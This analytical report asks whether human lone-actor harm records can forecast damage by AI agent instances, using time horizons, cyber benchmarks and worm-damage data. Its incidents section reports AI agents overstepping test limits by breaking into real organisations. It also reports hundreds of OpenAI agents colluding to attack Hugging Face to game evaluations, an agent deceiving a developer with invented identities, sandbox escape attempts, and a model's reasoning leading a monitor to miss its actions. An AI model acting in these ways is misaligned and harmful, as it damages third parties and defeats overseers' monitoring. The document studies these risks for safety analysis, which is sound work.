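For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide, so the correction hardly changes their horizons. But the data stop at about 30 hours, well short of a 60-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern continues for longer tasks, where difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply.

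They also list conditions for interpreting a horizon the way people do. The tasks should represent the real work of interest, and human time should have a consistent meaning across tasks. Human time should also predict which tasks an AI model can do, and equal increases in it should mean the same at different task lengths. One number for a model's ability and one for a task's difficulty should be enough to predict success. Overall, human time strongly predicts success on software tasks. The first condition is in doubt for a fraud, because METR's tasks don't include persuading anyone to pay for a course.

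The human times also contain errors. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An agent with an estimated horizon of 40 hours could then have a true horizon of 17 to 92 hours, and a 22% to 61% chance of completing the 60-hour task if b = 1.

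METR averages only the successful times, which can understate a task's length if many people gave up. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long in another respect, because professionals who already know a project would work faster than its contractors.

### Cyber horizons and token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons for cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its earlier estimate was eight months. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

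Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than this trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even within the token limit. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon because success rates were too high even on the longest tasks. The limit makes models comparable over time, but it makes each one look less capable than it is.

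Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cybersecurity tasks with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. This 3.4-fold increase is about as much as ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling rate.

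The same pattern appears in longer exercises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best run on a simulated corporate network completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. An expert would have needed only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for those steps, or 43%, so counting steps makes the agent look closer to finishing than counting hours. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. The networks had no active defenders, and the agents started with access to them.

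A horizon without a token budget is therefore incomplete. An analyst should separately record the human task time, the agent's running time, its token budget and the number of runs. An agent might finish a 60-hour task in six hours, but the task time is still 60 hours. Giving the agent five times as many tokens may raise its chance of success, which changes the horizon h but not the task time t.

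Parallel runs raise the chance of at least one success, but usually by less than they would if the runs were independent. An agent with a 50% chance on each of six independent runs has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. But among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 failed about a third of them every time, so six runs could raise its success rate across all tasks near its horizon to only about 67%, even if someone could always recognise the run that worked. The definition of a single actor also treats parallel runs as separate instances, so the best of six runs describes what a group can do.

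### One long task or twelve short ones

The man's 60 hours of cognitive work could be one long task or many short ones. Take an agent with h = 40 hours and b = 1, both invented for the example. For one 60-hour task, the curve gives

1 / (1 + 60/40) = 40%

Now suppose the same work consists of twelve 5-hour tasks that must all succeed. Each has a chance of 1/(1 + 5/40), or 89%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all twelve succeed is

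0.889^12 = 24%

Both calculations cover the same total number of hours, but they treat mistakes differently. The success rate for a 60-hour task includes runs in which the agent made a mistake and later fixed it. The twelve-task calculation assumes that any failed task ends the fraud. The two results would agree if each 5-hour task had a success rate of 92.7%, but the curve gives a slightly lower rate.

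METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. It calls a task long when each step depends on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system. A fraud contains both kinds of task, since writing twelve brochures is twelve short tasks and keeping one false story consistent for three months is a single long one.

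The steepness of the curve can reverse the comparison:

| Steepness b | One 60-hour task | Twelve 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 60% |
| 2 | 31% | 83% |

A steep curve means that the agent is very reliable on tasks well below its horizon, so dividing the work helps. The two options are about equal when b is 1.2. Dividing the work would also make no difference if the agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour. The success rate would then be 2^(−t/h), which gives 35% for either one 60-hour task or all twelve 5-hour tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* considers this kind of decay as an alternative to METR's curve.

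The 24% figure is also correct only if the twelve outcomes are independent. If a single weakness decided all of them, the agent would succeed at every task or none, and its chance of completing all twelve would be 89%. The actual chance is probably between these two figures, and closer to 89% the more alike the tasks are.

Second attempts could also help. If the agent noticed every failure and could retry once, and the results were independent, its chance of success would rise from 24% to 86%. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task are far from independent. In METR's data, an AI model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success for each task. A model that fails once is therefore likely to fail again. Some failures also can't be retried, such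 as when a customer has recognised a fraud.

Finally, the example assumes that every task is essential. If the fraud could still succeed after any two of the twelve tasks failed, the chance of success would again be 86%. Much of the work in a real plan is optional, and an analyst who treats everything the person did as required will underestimate the agent's chance of success.

### Results from real work

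Several companies and research groups have compared agents' benchmark scores with their performance on work that people needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. A single time horizon for all research work would hide that difference.

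Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate AI models' time horizons on real work. He estimates that the best models on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times the figure he derives from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one from Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models seems fairer, and when he does so the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

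Part of the remaining gap may come from differences between the tasks. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, while benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. The METR figures in Naam's comparison are also estimates from a general index of AI ability, not direct measurements.

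The OpenAI figures suggest a flatter curve as well as a shorter horizon. An 80% success rate at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours fit a curve with h = 2.3 hours and b = 0.57. The fit is rough because the two figures may describe different tasks and months. On that curve, the agent would have a 13% chance of completing the 60-hour task, but only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of completing all of twelve 5-hour tasks. When b is this low, the estimate depends more on how an analyst divides up the plan than on almost anything else.

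Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the first round met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a second round in November with six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. An agent that leads on benchmarks may therefore still be unable to do the work in a particular case.

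A score of 65% is partial credit, so it can't replace the success probability in the formula. An agent that meets 65% of the requirements on every task might complete none of the tasks. But fraudulent work doesn't have to meet an employer's standards. A brochure with a clumsy layout may still persuade the few customers a fraudster needs. The work should be judged by whether it would have been good enough for its purpose, which depends on how carefully the victims check.

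Coding shows the same gap between passing a test and doing useful work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed automatic tests. But METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. These successes are compatible with 12-minute horizons because the long coding tasks had results that a program could check. The cognitive hours of a crime should be sorted the same way, with a long horizon for hours that resemble checkable coding and a much shorter one for hours that depend on other people's reactions.

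### Waiting, trust and knowledge the agent already has

Some of the calendar time comes from the person's own life and would disappear for an agent. Human planners have jobs, get tired and lose their nerve, which probably accounts for much of the idle time in long plots. Other waiting comes from the outside world. A bank may take two weeks to open an account, and a customer may take a month to reply. An agent that writes ten times as fast still has to wait for both:

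shortest calendar time = longest chain of unavoidable waits + the agent's running time

Suppose the man spent 50 of his 90 days waiting for other people's decisions, one after another. An agent that did the 60 hours of cognitive work in six hours would still need just over 50 days, so the case would stay in the time window of a month to a year.

Waiting also limits the loss. Stealing from a monthly payroll might take a clerk an hour a month and an agent a minute, but both have to wait for each payroll to run. This is a reason to keep calendar time in the damage table rather than replace it with task time.

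Hours of work also don't capture trust. A clerk who commits fraud after ten years in a job may have authority over payments that no employer would give a stranger. Most of her work in those years was honest, so converting them all into task time would produce a task of about 20,000 hours and wrongly suggest that no agent could match her. An employer can also give an agent the same permissions on its first day. Trust is therefore a resource, and the analyst should code it as privileged access.

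Time spent building personal trust is harder to classify. Someone who befriends a victim over six months may spend only 20 hours writing, but sending every message in one afternoon would not create the same friendship. The 20 hours count as task time and the rest of the six months as waiting. Waiting is less of a burden for an agent, though, because it can do other work between messages or stop running. If it restarts without its working memory, it is a new instance and no longer the same actor for the comparison.

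An agent that already knows how training courses operate can skip the 60 hours the man spent learning, but its knowledge must then count as a resource, as existing skills do for people. If that knowledge is specialised, the agent should be grouped with people who had specialised skills. Comparing it with untrained people who had equally little time would make it look less dangerous than it is.

An agent still has to learn local facts. It may know how companies usually approve payments but not which manager at this one signs without reading. If 20 of the man's 60 learning hours went on such facts, the task time rises from 60 to 80 hours, and the chance of success on a single task with h = 40 and b = 1 falls from 40% to 33%. If the agent had to repeat all 60 learning hours, the chance would be 25%.

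The amount of study required presumably also makes some would-be fraudsters give up. Many of them never take a concrete step, so they aren't counted among the attempts. An agent that already has the knowledge wouldn't give up for that reason, which could raise the number of attempts even if the expected harm per attempt stayed the same.

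## Whether an AI agent instance belongs in the distribution

An analyst who knows an AI agent's task time, running time and permissions can find the cell of the table where it would go if it were a person. Using that cell's figures as a forecast for the agent depends on four premises:

1. The instance is about as able to cause harm as the people in the cell.
2. It has comparable time and resources.
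3. It has similar aims.
4. It meets similar opposition, meaning the controls, monitoring and people that might stop it.

If all four hold, then

P(harm ≥ x | instance, window, resources, attempt) ≈ P(harm ≥ x | person, window, resources, attempt)

The table controls only for time and resources, so its figures average over the abilities and aims of everyone who made an attempt, and over the opposition they faced. An AI agent instance could do exactly as much harm as a person in every situation and still have a different damage curve, because it would encounter those situations in different proportions.

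### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed cases that bear on these premises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The four incidents consist of seven runs, each by a single instance that worked for about 10 to 34 hours.

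Google and Meta confirmed similar cases. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified them as real. CBS News reports in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* that a Meta model entered one organisation's systems. Irregular, an outside testing company, was involved in the Google, Meta and Anthropic cases.

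The UK's AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, as many testers did at the time. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations.

The largest case involved agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

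| Case | Actors | Time window | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | One instance | 10 to 34 hours | Entered outside organisations' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four instances, same target | 10 to 34 hours each | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of company data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One instance | 10 to 34 hours | Malicious software ran on 15 systems, and the model entered one company's database |
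| Anthropic's internal research model | One instance | 10 to 34 hours | Entered one company's application |
| Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Entered three companies' systems |
| Meta's model | Unknown | Unknown | Entered one organisation's systems |
| AISI's tests | Mostly one instance, with some reuse by later ones | A day to a month | None found |
| OpenAI's agents | About 700 instances | A day to a month | Ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and limited private data |

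The resource level is "specialised skill or tools" in every case, because the agents had hacking skills that most adults lack but no permissions from their victims. The Anthropic runs fall on both sides of the one-day boundary. The fraud data have no cases at this resource level, so the human comparison figures would have to come from records of individual hackers.

Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Its cases look like honest mistakes, which the inclusion rules leave out. The Claude cases are harder to classify. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation.

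By September Anthropic no longer took that belief at face value. It showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be real only about 1% of the time. Opus 4.7 did recognise that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Both cases seem to belong in the data, with a label for disputed intent.

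Another rule requires the actor to decide on the act. The testers had ordered an attack, though not on these targets. An analyst who excludes people following orders could reasonably exclude all of these cases.

### Abilities and resources

An instance has no body, so it can't carry out most of the killings in the lone-actor datasets unless it persuades people to act for it. Lacking a body also limits it online. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to register an account. One route required a phone number, which most human hackers already have. Mythos 5 looked for money to buy one and failed.

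People can supply what the agent lacks. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused. If he had accepted the code without knowing what it did, the agent would still count as a single actor, because it stops being one only when someone knowingly helps it.

An instance usually has much broader knowledge than a person. Suppose a fraud requires expertise in law, accounting and software, and one would-be fraudster in a hundred has each skill. If the skills are independent, only one in a million has all three, so such frauds will be almost absent from the record. Every instance of an AI model may have all three. The resource level doesn't capture this, because it places someone with one specialised skill in the same row as someone with ten.

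AI agents' judgment is less reliable than humans'. Most of the OpenAI agents already had an answer that would have earned a passing score, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR used other AI agents to help analyse the incident and said those agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

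These differences make the first premise false in both directions. An agent may be well above the human range at tasks such as searching for weaknesses, and below it at deciding whether an attack makes sense. In the third Anthropic incident, a single instance scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could enter. A person could also do that with software, but few lone offenders in the fraud or violence data operated at that scale.

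### Human aims and agent aims

Few people in the record tried to do as much harm as possible. An embezzler with a $50,000 debt has little reason to take $5 million. The human curve therefore reflects what people wanted as well as what they could do.

Here is how much this could matter, with invented numbers. Suppose 2% of human attackers want to do the greatest possible harm and each has a 20% chance of exceeding some threshold. The other 98% have more limited aims and a 0.1% chance each. The overall probability is

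0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%

If every instance sought the greatest possible harm and was otherwise like a person, its probability would be 20%, about 40 times the human figure. If none did, it would be 0.1%, about a fifth of the human figure. The human data are compatible with both cases.

Nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that an agent pursued harm for its own sake. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the exercise. These agents' closest human counterparts may be rogue traders, who accept the risk of huge losses to achieve something else.

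But people who pursue something else usually stop eventually, because they get tired, feel guilty or fear prison. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. An agent's aims can also change during a run. OpenAI found that some agents adopted goals from other agents and stopped working on their own tasks.

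A malicious user could also give an agent a harmful aim directly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people misused the company's models for spying. Such a case belongs with human actors who have a new tool. The human distribution of aims still applies, although the tool may change how much harm each aim causes.

### Monitoring, shutdown and speed

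A company that runs an AI agent can record every action the agent takes, read much of its reasoning and shut it down at any time, none of which police can do to a suspect. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and tested whether the safeguards it had switched off for the exercises would have stopped them. Its cyberattack filters would have blocked all three. A more general filter, which checks each action for danger, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

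A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, the share rose to about 50%. An agent's explanations can therefore keep a monitor from flagging its actions, much as a trader's explanations can reassure a supervisor.

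The actual delays in detection were long compared with the runs. Anthropic found the first three incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April, and found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened. The two victims it could reach by the end of July had noticed nothing. OpenAI's agents began the main attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. AISI was faster and stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside the exercise for up to three days.

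Speed matters because the harm from a continuing theft is its rate multiplied by the time until someone stops it. If nothing forces it to wait, an agent that steals a hundred times as fast as a clerk takes as much in under four days as the clerk does in a year. The agent does less harm than the clerk does in that year if its employer catches it within a day, and about eight times as much if that takes a month.

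Deterrence is also part of opposition. The risk of prison keeps many people from attempting a crime and makes others stop early. An AI instance has no equivalent deterrent unless its training or instructions make it care about being shut down, which would also give it a reason to hide.

### Many instances of one model

A company can run the same model millions of times, so a small chance per run can still produce many attempts. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. If one run in ten million led to an attempt at real harm, that many runs would include about 48 attempts. A curve based on human actors could describe each attempt correctly without showing how many attempts there would be.

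These attempts would not be independent. Instances of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, whereas two fraudsters differ in knowledge, habits and nerve. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company and eventually recognised that it was real, and none stopped for that reason. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of 44.

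Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that makes every instance of it attack in a certain situation, and the other nine never attack. A thousand instances of a randomly chosen model in that situation would produce 100 attacks on average, but the actual number would be either 1,000 or zero. If each instance instead had an independent 10% chance of attacking, the average would be the same, but the number would nearly always be between 70 and 130. Someone responsible for stopping the attacks would therefore have to prepare for many more of them if the flaw is shared.

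Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between the outcomes of any two instances. For estimating an average, n correlated instances are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand instances are worth about ten. Correlated attempts also add less to the largest case on record than the same number of independent attempts, because they tend to fail at the same obstacle.

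The correlation between instances of the same model is only partial. Mythos 5 stayed within the exercise in 34 of its 43 runs at AISI. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. The same model's behaviour in the same situation varied by chance, which is a reason to rerun incidents before classifying their outcomes.

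### What 17 test runs can show

The seven runs from Anthropic and the ten from AISI are the only cases here for which the number of instances and their behaviour are reasonably clear. Nobody has published a dollar figure for the harm. Suppose all 17 count as attempts and none caused a loss of $1 million or more. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a loss that large would be about 16%. But only five models produced these runs, and if each model counts as one draw, the bound is 45%. The estimates for lone fraud, 5% and 19%, are both below 45% and would be even if doubled. So we can't yet tell from these incidents whether an instance does more or less harm than a person.

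They can't provide a rate of attempts either. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, about one in 23,500, involved a break-in at a real organisation. The 21% for Mythos 5 at AISI is almost 5,000 times as high, but Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across many kinds of test, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action in one difficult exercise with open internet access. Neither figure describes ordinary use, where safeguards are on and nobody has asked the model to attack anything.

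The harm in these cases may also be lower than it would have been elsewhere. Mythos 5's run at Anthropic is a censored case because the session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. However, the victims included security companies that deliberately install suspicious software in isolated systems, so the 15 affected systems are not equivalent to 15 ordinary victims.

Still, these runs show that one instance can enter a real organisation's systems within two days, without a person choosing that target or directing each step. Even a single success is enough to rule out a forecast that gives this no chance.

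### Copies and successors

A copy of an instance is a second actor, so the harm the two do together belongs in the data on groups. In July Anthropic reported that none of its models had tried to copy itself out of the test environment. The effect of copying would depend on how correlated the copies' outcomes are. If a hundred copies each have a 1% chance of causing some large harm, the chance that at least one does is 63% if their outcomes are independent and 1% if they all succeed or fail together.

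Handing work to a successor is harder to code, and it has already happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agent that started the main message board at OpenAI passed its research to another agent, which had the same task but a larger budget. The successor then organised much of the work. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to the successor. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

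Suppose 30 instances work in sequence for ten hours each, leaving notes for the next, and the last one steals $2 million. Coding each instance separately gives 30 attempts of under a day, of which one (3%) caused a large loss. Coding the chain as one campaign gives a single attempt of 300 hours. The first method counts 29 steps of a successful plan as failures and credits the last instance with the other instances' 290 hours of work. It is better to record the chain as a group, with its total duration and the individual instances as sub-entries.

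Even a single run can be less continuous than a person. During Mythos 5's run, the software twice condensed the model's working memory to make room for more. Anthropic later paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might rose from almost zero just before the second condensation to about 40% just after it. The run counts as one instance because it never stopped, but the model's view of its own situation changed abruptly without new outside evidence.

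### Lone individuals or state-backed hacking groups

If lone individuals are a poor match, state-backed hacking groups are the obvious alternative. These groups employ many specialists and can work on one target for months or years. The SolarWinds intrusion, which the American government attributes to Russian intelligence, began in 2019 and went undiscovered until December 2020. An AI agent resembles such a group in that it has many kinds of expertise, works around the clock and pursues goals that someone else assigned, without expecting to profit personally.

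A single instance can complete much less work than a group. Suppose a major espionage operation takes 10,000 hours of skilled human work. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon and b = 1 would have a 0.4% chance of completing it as one task, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have measured. A group of 700 agents running for about 14 hours each would total 10,000 hours of running time, although an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's.

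OpenAI's agents also organised themselves somewhat like a hacking group, with some looking for weaknesses, others searching for login details, and others coordinating. OpenAI concluded that the agents got much further by pooling their work than one agent might have alone. But they were much clumsier than a state-backed group that wanted to stay hidden would try to be. They interfered with each other's work, and in early July their activity overloaded a shared system at OpenAI and caused an outage.

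The choice therefore depends mainly on how many instances there are. One instance with no successor fits better with skilled individuals, while hundreds that share information fit better with groups. State-backed groups would be a poor source of extreme cases either way, because many spy and have good reason not to destroy what they are spying on. Their successes are also among the hardest to discover.

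### Ceiling, floor or no information

One argument for treating the human record as a rough ceiling is that billions of people, some brilliant and some with excellent access, have had decades to find ways of doing harm. If the main obstacles were locked doors, bank controls and other people, the same obstacles will stop an agent, which also has no body and works under closer observation. Anthropic's first three incidents fit this view, because the models used basic techniques and the damage was modest.

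OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws, which is evidence against treating the human record as a ceiling for an AI agent instance, but they worked as a group. A more basic problem is that the record isn't a ceiling even for people, as Omar Mateen's attack showed. At most, it could give a level of damage that few instances would exceed.

The opposite view is that the record is a lower bound on the damage an agent could do. An equally skilled agent with the same access could do anything a person did through a computer, faster and without fear or fatigue, and people rarely tried to do their worst. This argument is good if the agent can do every step. But a plan can fail because of one step the agent can't do, and Mythos 5 almost failed at opening an account. The distribution describes what attempts achieve on average, so an agent that could match the worst human cases might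 still have a lower curve if it made more foolish mistakes.

A sceptic can reply that the record is uninformative, because the premises are wrong in different directions by unknown amounts. Base rates also require a fairly stable population, and AI models change more within months than human fraudsters do from one year to the next. In one set of simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none.

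That argument is strong against using human data on aims or on the frequency of attempts. It is weaker for the size of a loss, because part of every loss depends on the target. A payroll account holds the same amount whether a clerk or an agent has the password, and a bank's rule that two people must approve a transfer applies to both. The human record is therefore most useful for privileged access, where an employer gives an agent permissions that an employee used to have. All the 2026 incidents fall under specialised skill, where the attacker's ability matters more and the human figures are hardest to apply to agents. For those cases, a model of what causes the harm may be a better guide than a base rate.

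## A worked case: computer worms released by individuals

A computer worm is a program that spreads between computers, by itself or when people open infected messages. In the years around 2000, hackers who seem to have worked alone released several that reached millions of computers. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, reviewed that record for GovAI, a research organisation, to estimate how much AI could add to the risk.

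Their cases come from a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer, who used to run a service that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes. As he explains in The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, an event had to cost at least $800 million in 2023 prices and affect many companies. He left out the Equifax breach, which cost $1.4 billion, because it affected only one company. He set the threshold at $800 million instead of $1 billion because that added two events, for a total of 21 since 1998, of which 17 were worms.

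### Who released the seventeen worms

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes by capability, ranging from individuals, who are hobbyists or professional hackers, to the most capable states. They attribute three of the 17 worms to individuals with some confidence and another five tentatively, and they do not attribute four. Criminal or political groups released three more. The remaining two are from 2017, when North Korea released WannaCry and Russia released NotPetya.

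| Worm | Year | Attribution to an individual | Computers infected | Damage per computer needed to reach $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Firm | 100,000 | $8,000 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Firm | 50 million | $16 |
| Klez | 2001 | Tentative | 7 million | $110 |
| SirCam | 2001 | Tentative | 2.3 million | $350 |
| SoBig | 2003 | Tentative | Over 1 million | Under $800 |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | Tentative | Over 75,000 | Under $10,700 |
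| MyDoom | 2004 | Tentative | 500,000 | $1,600 |
| Sasser | 2004 | Firm | 500,000 to 1 million | $800 to $1,600 |

A worm that infects a million computers will be noticed, but its author may never be identified, so the number released by individuals could be anywhere from three to 12. Even that range assumes that "individual" means one person, although the classes describe how capable an attacker was. Some people, for example, blame MyDoom on multiple disgruntled members of the open-source software community.

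All eight worms belong at the resource level "specialised skill or tools". Evidence on time exists for only three. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks to write, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight person-months. If one person worked full time, ILOVEYOU falls in the window of a day to a month, and the other two fall in the window of a month to a year. Someone writing ILOVEYOU in the evenings could easily have needed more than a month.

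### What the uncorrected data imply

An analyst who filled the table straight from the dataset would find that all eight worms did at least $800 million of damage, a rate of 100%. Eight worms in the 25 years from 1999 to 2023 would imply a 27% chance of at least one in any given year. The most damage by one person would be MyDoom's $67 billion, almost ten times Jérôme Kerviel's trading loss.

The figure is 100% only because the dataset's entry rule excludes worms that did less damage. The $67 billion figure has a different problem.

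### Damage figures nobody can check

Johansmeyer warns that the published estimates are impossible to verify. Where sources disagreed, he took the highest figure, partly to show that even the highest figures imply a smaller cyber risk than many people claim. His dataset lists $65 billion in damage from SoBig, while estimates at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

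Many of the largest early figures came from the security firm Mi2g, which never published its method. They imply that annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found 1.6-fold growth over the same years. Applied to the same 1999 figure, the survey's growth rate gives $4 billion for 2003 and Mi2g's gives about $120 billion. The 2003 figure matters a great deal to the total because Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) lists that year as the most severe since 1998.

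Another way to check a damage estimate is to divide it by the number of infected computers. MyDoom's $67 billion works out to $134,000 for each of 500,000 computers. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of NotPetya, which left many computers beyond repair, at about $17,000 per infection. MyDoom would have cost $8.5 billion at that rate. This method can help identify estimates that are too high, but not correct them, since applying the same rate to ILOVEYOU's 50 million computers gives an absurd $850 billion.

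The check also casts doubt on whether some worms belong in the data. Melissa would have needed to do $8,000 of damage per computer without destroying any data, and its author's plea agreement put the damage at more than $80 million, a tenth of the threshold. SQL Slammer is less clear, because it did its harm by clogging networks and so affected computers it never infected. Counting both as below the threshold leaves six of the eight, or 75%. Among the four worms without an attribution, Mimail fails the check badly, because it would have needed to do $38,000 of damage per computer.

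The evidence is better for the 2017 attacks. Halstead and Righetti found one study of NotPetya with a published method, which counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion among their customers. The study left out Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were, but included sales that may have moved to rivals. They estimate the total damage at about $10 billion. For WannaCry, they get at most $4 billion by applying NotPetya's cost per computer, and about $1 billion by scaling up from the losses of English hospitals.

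WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been far worse. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry's damage after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had tried to confine it to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017.

The doubtful figures also affect the tail. In War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer put the total for his 21 events at $310.4 billion, an average of $14.8 billion, or 18.5 times the threshold. By the formula applied to lone fraud, this gives an α of about 2.06, so the mean is only just finite. SoBig and MyDoom make up 43% of the total. Dividing those two figures by 30, as the comparison for 2003 suggests, lowers the average to $8.7 billion but raises α only to 2.10. This rough fit mixes worms released by individuals with attacks by groups and states, but eight worms would be far too few to fit separately.

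Whether states or everyone else did more damage depends on the correction. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the damage from states at $40 billion over 26 years. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* puts the damage from all events from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion, which leaves about $286 billion for everyone else, or about seven times the states' total. If that $286 billion were 30 times too high, the corrected figure would be about $9.5 billion, less than the $11 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimate for the two 2017 worms alone.

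### The missing small worms

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) has since extended the dataset to 24 events, but still includes only catastrophes. To estimate harm per attempt, we also need data on worms that did little damage. *Quantification of cyber risk* gives a rough idea of how many cases an $800 million threshold excludes. In its data on cyber losses, 85% of events cost less than $2 million, 1.4% cost more than $100 million and 0.17% cost more than $1 billion. Interpolating between the last two figures, we estimate that about 0.2% cost more than $800 million.

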